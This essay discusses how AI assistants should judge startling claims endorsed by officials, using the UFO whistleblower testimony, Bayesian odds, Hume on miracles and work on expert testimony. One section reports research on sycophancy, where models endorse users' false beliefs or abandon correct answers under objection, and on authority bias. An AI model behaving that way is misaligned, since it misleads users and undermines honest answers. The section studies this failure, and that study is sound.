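# How AI assistants should weigh extraordinary claims endorsed by credentialed officials

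## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants are computer programs, built on large language models, that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to check startling claims, many of which are endorsed by officials or official bodies, such as a retired general, a health agency or a group of former ministers. Philosophers and courts have long asked how much such endorsements should count, and have treated this as a problem about witnesses. Companies that build assistants now face the same problem in practice, because their products answer questions about such claims every day.

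Suppose a user writes that a decorated former intelligence officer swore to Congress that the US government holds alien craft, and asks whether it is true. In a similar real case in July 2023, David Grusch, a retired Air Force major, testified that the government was concealing a long-running programme to retrieve and reverse-engineer unidentified flying objects, which the Pentagon denied, according to PBS's *Whistleblower tells Congress the U.S. is concealing 'multi-decade' program that captures UFOs* (2023).

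An assistant can answer badly in two ways. It can reply that the claim is very probably true because a man with that record would not invent such a thing under oath, which treats rank as proof. Or it can dismiss the claim as a UFO conspiracy theory without examining any evidence. That verdict may well be right, but the assistant would have given the same reply to a true claim that sounded equally odd. ABC7's *'Investigate these claims'* recorded that Grusch told the subcommittee he was relaying information from other people. The user badly needs to know this, and both replies leave it out.

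Believing a claim because of who said it is as serious an error as dismissing one because it sounds strange, and a crude correction for either error tends to produce the other. For example, an assistant that has learned to distrust officials will wrongly dismiss an official's true claim about something unlikely.

The same two dangers appear in philosophical work on testimony, which is someone's statement that a thing is so, offered as a reason to believe it. The main dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* is over what a hearer needs before believing a speaker. Reductionists, who go back to David Hume, require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. They argue that without this requirement, a hearer could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger. Their opponents hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless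 something counts against it. They say that otherwise a traveller could not accept directions from a stranger, and small children could learn nothing from their parents.

In the case of the officer and the alien craft, the two camps are closer than they sound, because both require someone to weigh the claim. The hearer loses the presumptive right when they have good reason to think the statement is unlikely to be true, and a very improbable claim is enough to give them that reason. The reductionist can grant that a long service record is a positive reason of some kind, but must then ask whether it bears on this subject.

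### What an assistant has to go on

Most of what an assistant can draw on comes from training. The developer repeatedly adjusts a model until it predicts well how passages in an enormous body of text continue. That text ends at a date called the training cut-off, so it doesn't cover later events. If an assistant's training text ended in the summer of 2026, it would not include Grusch's interview that autumn about a shootout with reptilian aliens, a story he admits he heard second-hand. The assistant would have to find a page such as IBTimes UK's *UFO Whistleblower Claims US Forces Had a Deadly Shootout* (2026) to learn of the interview.

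Many assistants can search the web while preparing an answer, and the software adds the pages they find to the text from which the model works. The user's message goes into the same text. In the example, the user has asserted that the officer was decorated, that he was under oath and that he said the government holds alien craft, and any of these could be slightly wrong. Labels may show the model which words came from a web page and which from the user, but they don't show which are true.

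Learning to predict text, a stage called pre-training, does not by itself make a model a helpful assistant, so developers add further stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The model first goes from pre-training to instruction tuning, where it learns from selected requests paired with suitable responses. Then, in preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.

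Preference training can teach an assistant to agree with users who are wrong, because a rater who doesn't know which of two replies is correct may prefer the one that agrees with them. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies raters will favour, and use its scores to train the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied questions on which the user holds a false belief. They showed that if replies endorsing the belief score higher on average than replies correcting it, even a little training on those scores makes endorsement more common. The size of the shift depends partly on how divided the assistant's replies were beforehand. If it already gave the same verdict nearly every time, whatever the user thought, almost nothing changes.

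The resulting fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and point out that it implies calculated insincerity for gain. Applied to a language model, the word describes a pattern in its replies without implying a motive.

Raters are probably not the main cause of sycophancy, though. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. By the end of instruction tuning, every model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training. The models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, and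 the results may differ for large commercial models. But the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe seems to amplify sycophancy that mostly came from earlier training.

Authority bias is a model's separate tendency to accept an answer because of the status of the source it is attributed to. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that wrong endorsements misled models more as the supposed endorser's expertise rose. Some deference is sensible, because a professor of the subject is right more often than a passer-by. It becomes a problem when the model gives status more weight than the speaker's reliability on that subject warrants.

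Deferring to credentialed sources and giving in to a user's objections are worth distinguishing because they seem to emerge at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on five families of models. Even models fresh from pre-training gave a professor's answer more weight than that of a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Dropping a correct answer merely because the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model that had gone through later training. The tests used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models that answered without reasoning first, so the finding may not fully apply to current assistants. Still, a developer who trains one tendency away can't assume the other is gone too.

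Sycophancy and authority bias can push an assistant in the same direction or in opposite directions. If the user writes "surely this is true, he was under oath", both push towards belief. If the user writes "surely this is nonsense", the officer's rank pushes towards belief and the wish to agree with the user pushes towards disbelief. The assistant might then give a moderate answer by accident.

### Credence and calibration

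A yes or no is usually not an honest answer to whether a startling claim is true. It is better to give a credence, the probability that a person or model assigns to the claim. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the convention that someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. The prior is the credence held before new evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is used to calculate the revised credence.

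A language model's "confidence" can mean either the probability it writes when a user asks how sure it is, or a signal in its internal computations from which researchers can estimate whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signal is well calibrated and that the stated confidence is nearly independent of it. An assistant has to get the stated confidence right because that is the only one users see.

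An assistant weighs these claims well when it is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it states match how often the claims turn out to be true. Yudkowsky writes in *Well-calibrated probabilities* that things given 70% should happen around 70% of the time. Suppose an assistant gives 70% to each of ten claims, five made by officials and five by people without any title.

| Who made the claim | Number of claims | Stated credence | Proved true |
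|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | 70% | 2 |
| People without a title | 5 | 70% | 5 |
| All | 10 | 70% | 7 |

Seven of the ten claims proved true, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated overall. But the rows above show that it overrated the officials by thirty percentage points and underrated everyone else by the same amount, and the errors cancelled. A good overall score can therefore hide both faults. Ten claims are also too few to establish that an assistant is miscalibrated. If it gave each of ten claims a 70% chance and was well calibrated, five or fewer would still prove true about 15% of the time by chance.

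Real tallies can look much worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to state its chance for each. Across the 87 problems that passed their checks, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Although the model greatly overestimated its chances overall, it could rank the problems by difficulty. It solved three of the eight problems to which it gave 80 to 89%, and only two of the 42 to which it gave 50 to 59%. A model might do better at judging a stranger's testimony, which is a different task from predicting its own success in mathematics. Still, the result shows that a capable model's percentages need checking before anyone relies on them.

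A model that knows more is not necessarily better calibrated. When *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Which claims are extraordinary

An extraordinary claim is one that was very improbable given everything known before the present testimony. The testimony is excluded so that it isn't counted twice, as it would be if an officer's statement raised a listener's initial estimate of how likely alien craft are and the listener then added the statement as evidence.

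The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and that people have since used the saying to discredit research on anomalies. Drawing on Hume, Deming counts a claim as extraordinary only if a mass of existing evidence directly contradicts it, not merely because it is new or conflicts with what most people think. This test is a useful corrective but perhaps too strict. No mass of observations directly contradicts the existence of a hidden hangar. The claim about alien craft is improbable instead because nobody has yet established a single case of the kind.

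Mary Murphy, a contributor to the discussion *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, objects to the whole category of extraordinary claims. Murphy argues that a claim is extraordinary only relative to prevailing knowledge, which reflects who has done science and how. Strict criteria would then favour the people who produced that knowledge. Any prior is relative in this way, because it can only rest on what people have found out so far. The influence of who has done science, and how, is a reason to ask what a prior rests on and keep it open to revision, but it does not make all claims equally likely.

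In practice, the more common mistake is to call a claim extraordinary when it is something else. Some claims are merely disreputable, meaning that people lose standing for believing them. Conspiracy theories are the usual example. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes a warning from Juha Räikkä and Lee Basham that stories about lizard people secretly ruling the planet may lead people to reject better-evidenced claims of conspiracy out of hand. But officials do sometimes conspire, and a claim that three of them hid a report may need only ordinary evidence.

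Other claims are politically charged. An allegation that a minister took bribes can split a country along party lines, but the split doesn't affect the claim's prior, which depends on how often ministers take bribes. Still others concern unexplained things. When a pilot films an object that analysts cannot identify, the claim that it is unidentified is ordinary. Saying that it came from another world is a further claim, and the analysts' failure to identify the object lends that claim little support until somebody has ruled out more mundane explanations.

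The user's question about the officer combines several claims. It is not very improbable that colleagues told him about a secret programme, and not wildly improbable that the government keeps some secret programme for recovering fallen objects. The claim that the objects are alien is extraordinary. An assistant that gives all of these claims the same credence will be wrong about some of them.

### Why the matter weighs more for an assistant

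A person who gives official credentials too much weight misleads themselves and perhaps a few friends, some of whom will be more skeptical and say so. An assistant with the same bias repeats the mistake across millions of conversations. If it overrates sworn testimony, it does so for everyone who asks about it, and the errors all run in one direction. This scale also makes the bias worth exploiting, and anyone who learns that the assistant defers to titles can do so by supplying one.

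An assistant also rarely gets to question the witness. Subcommittee members could ask Grusch who had told him what and follow up on vague answers. The assistant has to rely on the transcript, if it has one, and the user may have seen only a headline. It can read the full testimony, the denial and the earlier history much faster than most people can, but that helps only if it weighs them well.

Several questions follow. How far can testimony raise the probability of an unlikely claim? What may a listener infer from a credential, meaning a rank, office, clearance, degree or past post that someone cites as a reason to trust a speaker? How much do several witnesses add if they all heard the story from the same few people? How much should an official denial count when the claim is that officials are hiding something, and what changes when a government agency makes the startling claim itself? How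 should a credence change when the author or publisher withdraws the statement behind it? The remaining questions concern AI: how language models respond to authorities, what an assistant should say and what its developers require of it, how to test whether it weighs officials' claims well, and how to train it to do so.

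## How far testimony can raise the probability of an unlikely claim

Testimony can make an unlikely claim much more probable and still leave it improbable. Bayes' rule shows by how much, most simply when it works with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

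The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of one in a million, and a witness is 200 times more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. The testimony multiplies the odds by 200, which raises the probability to about one in 5,000. An assistant should tell the user that the testimony makes the claim much more probable, but that the claim is still very unlikely to be true.

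### What limits a single witness

The figure of 200 is only an illustration. In a real case the ratio depends heavily on how easily the witness could have come to say the same thing if it were false. The witness might have made an honest mistake, or believed someone who was deceiving them. They might be lying, or a reporter might have garbled what they said. Suppose the witness would certainly speak up if the claim were true, and that a false report could arise in these ways, with made-up probabilities:

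| How the false report arises | Probability if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| Honest error | 0.30% |
| Someone deceived the witness | 0.10% |
| The witness is lying | 0.05% |
| Someone misreported the witness | 0.05% |
| Total | 0.50% |

The ratio is one divided by 0.5%, or 200. Suppose an oath and a spotless record convince the listener that the witness is not lying. The total falls to 0.45%, and the ratio rises only to 222. If investigators also rule out deception and misreporting, honest error still limits the ratio to 333 and the claim's probability to about one in 3,000. The most common kind of error therefore limits how far a single witness can raise the probability, however thoroughly investigators rule out the others. People who defend a witness who makes a startling claim often argue that he had no reason to lie, but lying accounts for only a tenth of the original 0.5% in this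 example.

In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher John Earman works through a similar case, in which a religious enthusiast honestly reports what she thinks she saw. The probability of the miracle given her report then depends on the chance that she would be deceived if no miracle had happened. Unless that chance is small enough to offset the miracle's tiny prior probability, the miracle remains improbable.

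### Hume's argument against miracles

David Hume reached a similar conclusion without Bayes' rule, in an essay called "Of Miracles" that he published in 1748. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, follows the argument through the text. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Experience is the only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person proportions belief to the evidence.
2. Trust in testimony also rests on experience. It should vary with the number of witnesses, their character and the way they tell their story.
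3. The more unusual the reported event, the less the testimony is worth, because experience of how the world works now counts against experience of how reliable witnesses are.
4. A miracle would break a law of nature. Uniform experience supports such laws, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as experience can supply.
5. No testimony can therefore establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

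The listener should compare how improbable the event is with how improbable it is that the testimony is false and, as Hume puts it in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, "always reject the greater miracle". Hume later adds that no miracle has ever had enough witnesses of such good sense, education and learning as to rule out delusion. He also remarks that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and readily pass on stories that provide them.

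Hume's example of an Indian prince is a warning against dismissing strange claims quickly. The prince refused to believe the first reports he heard that water freezes. Hume thought he reasoned justly, but the reports were true. Hume tried to reduce the problem by classing ice as extraordinary for the prince but not miraculous. A recovered alien craft would also be extraordinary but not miraculous, since it need not break any law of nature.

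Philosophers disagree about how much Hume's argument achieves. Earman reads its conclusion as close to a tautology: testimony makes a miracle credible only if the miracle is more probable than not, given the testimony. Millican thinks Hume was describing a real method, in which the listener assesses the witness and the event separately and then compares them. The method works for a medical test with two possible results. If a disease affects one person in a million, most positive results from even a very good test are false, and overlooking this is called the base rate fallacy. But the method fails when a witness could have been wrong in many ways.

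### The lottery objection

Richard Price, a minister, published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes died. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, finds that Price wrote roughly half of it and did the work to refute Hume on miracles. Price attacked Hume openly in a 1767 dissertation, which Earman reprints. Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three when it reports uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets. Hume's rule would have readers reject all these reports, because each event is rarer than a mistake by the newspaper, yet two thirds of the reports are true. The problem is starker with lotteries, where any particular result is enormously improbable beforehand, yet people rightly believe the first ordinary report of it.

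Bayes' rule explains why they are right. Earman describes a witness who misreports one draw in ten and who announces that ticket 79 has won. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets. If 79 won, the chance that she announces it is 90%. If another ticket won, she would have to make a mistake and also happen to pick 79 from the 9,999 wrong numbers, which has a chance of about one in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is about 90,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of 9 to 1 in favour. In a bigger lottery each ticket is less likely to win, but each particular mistake is also rarer, so the probability that she is right is still 90%.

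This works only because the witness, when she misreports, is equally likely to announce any of the wrong numbers. If she has bet on 79 and announces it whenever she misreports, the ratio drops to nine and the probability that 79 was drawn falls to less than one in a thousand.

Price drew too broad a lesson from such cases. He thought that an honest witness who errs one time in ten gives a probability of nine in ten to whatever she reports, however improbable it was before. He applied this to a witness who draws a ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball, and reports that it is black. But with only two colours, anyone who misjudges a white ball must call it black. White balls are so much more common that most reports of black are mistakes, and Earman's method puts the correct probability that the ball is black at one in 12.

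The claim about alien craft is much more like the black ball than the lottery ticket. People who are wrong about what a secret programme contains are probably drawn to some of the thousands of possible stories more than others, and films, books and earlier witnesses have made alien craft one of the most likely wrong answers. Price conceded that a marvellous story tempts people to deceive because it attracts attention. Alien craft are also already famous, so the argument that nobody would invent something so strange is weak.

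Extra detail alone does little to make a claim more probable. A witness may report exactly twelve craft rather than "some craft", but an invented story could include that number just as easily. Detail becomes strong evidence when someone confirms it and the witness had no ordinary way of knowing it.

Millican corrects Hume's rule so that the listener should compare the probability of the event with the probability of a false report of that particular event. The corrected rule doesn't justify dismissing strange claims as a class, because applying it requires finding out how often people falsely report things of that kind.

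### Adding witnesses

Independent witnesses can quickly overcome a low prior because each one multiplies the odds again. If the prior is one in a million and each witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 200, one witness raises the probability to about one in 5,000, two raise it to about 4%, and three raise it to about 89%.

The mathematician Charles Babbage used this result against Hume in 1838. He supposed that a trillion people had died without coming back to life, and that each witness to a resurrection told one falsehood for every ten truths. He calculated that if twenty-five such witnesses agreed without colluding, their testimony would satisfy even a strict reading of Hume's test.

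Earman shows that each witness only has to be more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false, which is a weaker condition than Babbage's assumption that witnesses are right more often than wrong. Someone who would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false is a poor witness, since the ratio of those probabilities is only 1.5. Thirty-five such witnesses would still raise a prior probability of one in a million to above 50%. If the ratio is exactly one, no number of witnesses changes the probability.

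The witnesses must be independent in the sense that a listener who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one witness's testimony to predict the next's. Witnesses who share a source fail this condition, and people who have merely watched the same documentaries can fail it too.

Earman accepts the theorem but does not believe in alien abductions. He says he would not believe in them even if hundreds of millions of people reported them, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. He suspects that media stories explain why people who report abductions draw similar pictures of their captors, and he doubts that these people meet even the minimal standard of reliability. He admits that this is a personal opinion, which only research into collective hysteria and particular cases could support. The theorem therefore shows that testimony can in principle make such a claim credible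 if the prior is above zero, but it does not settle what to think of any actual group of witnesses.

### Making Sagan's slogan exact

Odds give a precise meaning to the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If the prior odds are 1 to a million, the claim becomes more likely than not only when the combined likelihood ratio of all the evidence exceeds a million. For a probability of 95%, the ratio must be 19 million. The idea is much older than Sagan. *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) lists the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and Hume as forerunners, and Earman quotes a similar demand from Hume's contemporary Peter Annet.

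The philosopher Robert Larmer explains that "extraordinary" describes the strength of the evidence, not its type. That strength depends on how badly the ordinary explanations account for the evidence. A few good independent witnesses could supply a likelihood ratio in the millions, while a piece of odd-looking metal might provide almost no support. The web page *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* shows this by writing the slogan as Bayes' theorem, with one startling explanation competing against a list of mundane ones. People often assume instead that the evidence must be of a special type. One contributor to the online discussion *Dealing with UFO claims*, for example, rejects sworn testimony, documents and blurry images as a class, on the ground that words are just words.

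Deming complains that the slogan is vague and that people use it to protect orthodoxy. Putting numbers into it removes the vagueness, but a defender of the accepted view can still choose a prior so low that no realistic evidence would overcome it, or lower the prior whenever new evidence arrives. A partial safeguard is to write down the prior, and the evidence that would change one's mind, before looking at the case.

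Earman objects that the slogan is a platitude. In the eighteenth-century dispute over miracles, believers also agreed that a miracle needed very strong evidence, and some thought they had it. A critic had to examine that evidence to show that they were wrong.

### How many credentialed witnesses to expect

The calculations so far apply to a witness the listener picked in advance. In practice, witnesses decide whether to come forward, and the public hears only from those who do. This matters when many people hold the credential. According to ClearanceJobs, a US trade site, roughly 5.5 million people were eligible for a security clearance in early fiscal year 2026. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million were in jobs that used one.

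These figures are approximate. The Department of War's count includes people who have left but remain eligible, and it omits four intelligence agencies, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that more than 60% of the roughly 300 official clearance statistics it examined were inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

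Suppose, for illustration, that one eligible person in 100,000 sincerely but wrongly believes that the government holds alien craft, and says so in public. That would produce 55 credentialed witnesses even if no craft existed. About 1.3 million people had a Top Secret clearance in 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022), so counting only them would still leave 13 witnesses. On these assumptions, a user who says that a man with a clearance has vouched for the craft is describing something that would almost certainly have happened even if the craft didn't exist.

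How many witnesses would be surprising depends on how many more would speak if the claim were true. Suppose a real programme would add ten genuine whistleblowers, so that one should expect 65 witnesses instead of 55, and that people decide independently whether to speak. The likelihood ratio for the whole group then depends on the count as follows:

| Witnesses who come forward | Likelihood ratio for the claim |
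|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 1.02 |
| 80 | 29 |
| 100 | about 820 |

If one in 100,000 clearance holders sincerely endorses a false claim, there should be about 55 mistaken witnesses. A hundred credentialed witnesses would then be strong evidence, sixty would be almost no evidence, and fifty would count against the claim. If the error rate is one in 50,000, there should be about 110 mistaken witnesses, so a hundred would be no surprise. The number of witnesses therefore means little until somebody has estimated the error rate. One way to estimate it would be to count how many clearance holders have sincerely and publicly endorsed some unrelated claim that later proved false.

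A clearance by itself adds little support to the claim, because most holders would know nothing about such a programme even if it existed. With the same numbers, hearing the claim from a holder about whom the listener knows nothing else has a ratio of 65 to 55, or about 1.2, far below the 200 assumed earlier. A higher ratio requires something that distinguishes this witness from the millions of other clearance holders, such as documented access to the programme.

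This doesn't show that any particular witness is mistaken. If the programme were real, its ten whistleblowers would be mixed in with 55 people who were wrong, and a listener who dismissed all 65 would also dismiss the ten who were right.

### Where the prior comes from

All these results depend on a chosen prior, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Unlike bribery among ministers, recovered alien craft have no record of past cases from which to estimate a prior, and every method of setting one without such a record has serious faults.

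Under the rule Babbage used, something that has failed to happen in m cases has a 1 in m + 2 chance of happening in the next. If investigators had explained 1,000 sightings and none was alien, the next would have a 1 in 1,002 chance of being alien. The rule ignores the subject, so it would give the same chance of a unicorn after 1,000 sightings that turned out not to be unicorns. The answer also depends on which cases one counts. Sightings by pilots, officials' claims about secret programmes and officials' claims about aliens may have very different track records. Earman raises this problem for miracles, noting that religious enthusiasts in general may often be deceived, but a group determined to keep out false miracles might rarely be.

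Another approach is to break the claim into steps and multiply their probabilities. Earman gives the first steps in explaining why he would not set the prior for alien visitors at zero. Many stars have planets, some of these presumably suit life, and evolution may have produced beings capable of space travel on some of those. The officer's claim also requires that they came here, that the government obtained a craft, and that the secret held. There are thus five uncertain steps after the existence of planets. If the probability estimate for each could be off by a factor of ten, the product could be off by a factor of 100,000.

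Setting the prior to zero to avoid this work would prevent any evidence from raising it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone with that prior could not come to believe the craft exists even after seeing it on public display.

Among Bayesians who treat probabilities as personal opinions, two people can hold very different priors without either breaking the rules. They can still find out how much their disagreement matters. Here are several priors, each combined with witnesses whose ratio is 200:

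| Prior | After one witness | Independent witnesses needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 3 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002% | 4 |

People whose priors differ by a factor of a million agree that one such witness is not enough, and their estimates of how many would be enough differ by only two. An assistant can therefore often say that a claim remains unlikely without defending an exact prior. The choice of prior matters more for less extraordinary claims. If the claim is that three officials hid a report, one such witness raises a prior of one in ten to a probability of 96%, and a prior of one in 100 to 67%.

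The opening post of *Dealing with UFO claims* argues for saying "I don't know" instead of giving a probability. It argues that people who reason from a low prior straight to "no aliens" see no need to investigate, and that if enough people do this, better evidence will never come out. It also argues that probability theory offers no protection against possibilities nobody has thought of. Critics replied that anyone who calls for congressional hearings is already assuming a reasonable chance of finding something. One critic gave aliens an extremely low probability but still favoured an investigation, because military misconduct or deception seemed likely enough to justify it.

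The critics seem right that someone can hold a low credence and still want to investigate. But the author's position has some force against false precision. Someone who cannot defend one in a million over one in 100 million should not state either as if they had measured it. Still, "I don't know" is misleading when it leaves out what the speaker does know. A user who hears it about alien craft may take it to mean roughly even odds, and nobody can check it for calibration afterwards. An assistant can admit its uncertainty about the prior and still tell the user that the claim is very unlikely by saying something like "well under 1%, though I can't say how far under."

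## What a credential shows about a claim

A security clearance alone hardly raises the probability that a startling claim is true. A credential is stronger evidence when it means the speaker would probably have said something else if the claim were false. To judge this, a listener has to work out what the credential certifies and what the speaker actually claimed.

### Four statements that reports run together

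A headline such as "Former defence minister reveals alien contact" combines four statements:

1. The official said it.
2. The official believes it.
3. The official was placed to know it.
4. It is true.

A recording settles whether the official made the claim. Evidence of sincerity, such as having told the same story for years and lost friends over it, supports the conclusion that the official believes it. Whether the official was in a position to know depends on what their work gave them access to, and when. The user is usually asking whether the claim is true, but a headline saying that an official "reveals" something is evidence only that the official said it.

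In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses an example to distinguish believing a claim from being in a position to know it. A man resting in his parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may be sincere, but he could not have seen the cars.

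People often defend an official's claim with evidence for something else. "She is a woman of integrity" and "she had no reason to lie" are evidence that she is sincere. "She ran the department" is evidence that she was in a position to know only if the department would have handled the matter and told her about it. A good test is whether she would have found out if the claim were false. If she would have heard nothing either way, her statement is very weak evidence.

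Showing that an official was in no position to know whether a claim is true removes a reason to believe the claim, but does not show that it is false. The listener's confidence in the claim should return to roughly where it was before the official spoke.

### What a credential can certify

Credentials certify at least four different things, and many certify only one of them.

| What the credential certifies | Example | What it leaves open |
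|---|---|---|
| Access to information | A clearance for a particular programme | Whether the holder looked, and understood what they saw |
| Competence to interpret it | A doctorate in radar engineering | Whether the holder has seen the evidence in this case |
| Authority to speak for a body | The post of ministry spokesperson | Whether the body is right |
| A record of accuracy | A list of past predictions that came true | Whether the new question resembles the old ones |

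A general may have seen a secret radar recording but lack the training to tell an aircraft from an equipment fault, while a radar engineer who has that training may never see the recording. A ministry spokesperson may know nothing about radar but be the only one of the three who can commit the ministry to a position.

A record of accuracy is the most useful of the four and the one that titles certify least often. Armies promote people for leading others and running things, and nobody tracks how often a colonel's surprising beliefs turn out to be true. Even long experience in a subject doesn't guarantee accuracy. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. This can't hold for every kind of question,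 since astronomers are far better than novices at predicting eclipses. But a judgment about what explains a few secret documents is probably closer to the uncertain judgments Mizrahi describes.

### Leaving office, taking an oath and selling a book

Officials who leave office can speak more freely because they no longer have to please a superior or worry about promotion. They also lose the authority to speak for their former employer, and their knowledge becomes more dated every year. Duties of secrecy usually outlast the job. In the United States, former intelligence officers must submit writing about their work for review before they publish it. The reviewers look for classified information and do not vouch for the rest, so government approval to publish a book is not evidence that its claims are true.

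An oath makes lying riskier but does little to prevent honest mistakes, because perjury means swearing to something one does not believe. It therefore supports the second statement but not the third. It also covers only the exact words, so someone who swears that colleagues told him about alien craft has sworn only that the conversation happened.

A book or film to sell gives the speaker a reason to invent or embellish. In the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 200, lying accounted for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.5% chance of a false report. If the prospect of royalties makes lying ten times as likely, the total rises to 0.95% and the ratio falls to about 105, so the testimony loses about half its weight. It still counts as evidence because people with true stories write books too. Money explains much less if the official was saying the same thing for years before there was anything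 to sell.

Money can also distort sincere people's judgment. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may be because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Still, a favourable result from a company's study deserves less weight than the same result from a non-profit's, and an unfavourable one probably deserves more, because it goes against the sponsor's interest.

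### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who disagree, when the novice cannot rely on his own opinion of the subject. An assistant knows far more than a novice about published science, but it is in much the same position when officials disagree about the contents of a secret file. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

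Novices can't check many of the premises in experts' arguments. But if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, a novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs of knowledge, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing the subject.

**Agreement from other experts.** Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that extra supporters sometimes add nothing. Suppose one expert has endorsed a claim and a second then agrees. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

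probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is false

A disciple who accepts everything a guru believes will agree with probability one whether the guru is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is one, so the disciple's agreement does not change the odds that the guru is right. The same is true of a less devoted follower who agrees 80% of the time in either case. A second expert adds weight only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right, either because they investigated separately or because they tested the first expert's reasons. If they would endorse 80% of the first expert's true claims and only 20% of the mistaken ones, their agreement multiplies the odds by four.

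Appraisals by other experts include formal credentials. A degree shows that established authorities were satisfied with the holder's grasp of the methods and facts they consider basic. It is therefore a kind of agreement among experts and has the same weakness as other such agreement. If a whole field shares a bias, its degrees certify people who share it.

**Interests and biases.** A listener can often discover who pays an expert, even when the subject is too technical to follow. Biases that a whole discipline shares are much harder for an outsider to detect. Researchers competing for funds, for instance, may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence.

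Goldman thinks **track records** may be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can later check some answers that only a specialist could give at the time. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Somebody who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if nobody else can follow the reasoning. An official with inside knowledge of a hidden programme could build such a record by naming a site or a contract that outsiders later confirm. An assistant can search for such statements and see how they turned out.

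*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little prospect of settling such questions themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them better justified beliefs. This doubt is strongest when two real specialists disagree. Many startling claims from officials are easier to judge, because the official lacks the relevant expertise that the specialists have.

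### Experts outside their field

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested these claims and concluded that the vitamin had no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless work. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, adds that makers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's vitamin C campaign.

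Ballantyne says experts trespass when they rely on their competence in one field to pass judgment in another where they lack it. On his account, an expert needs both enough evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An intelligence officer who has handled a strange piece of metal may lack the skill to determine where it came from, and a metallurgist who has never examined it lacks the evidence. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions outside their field, but not to their looking into questions there.

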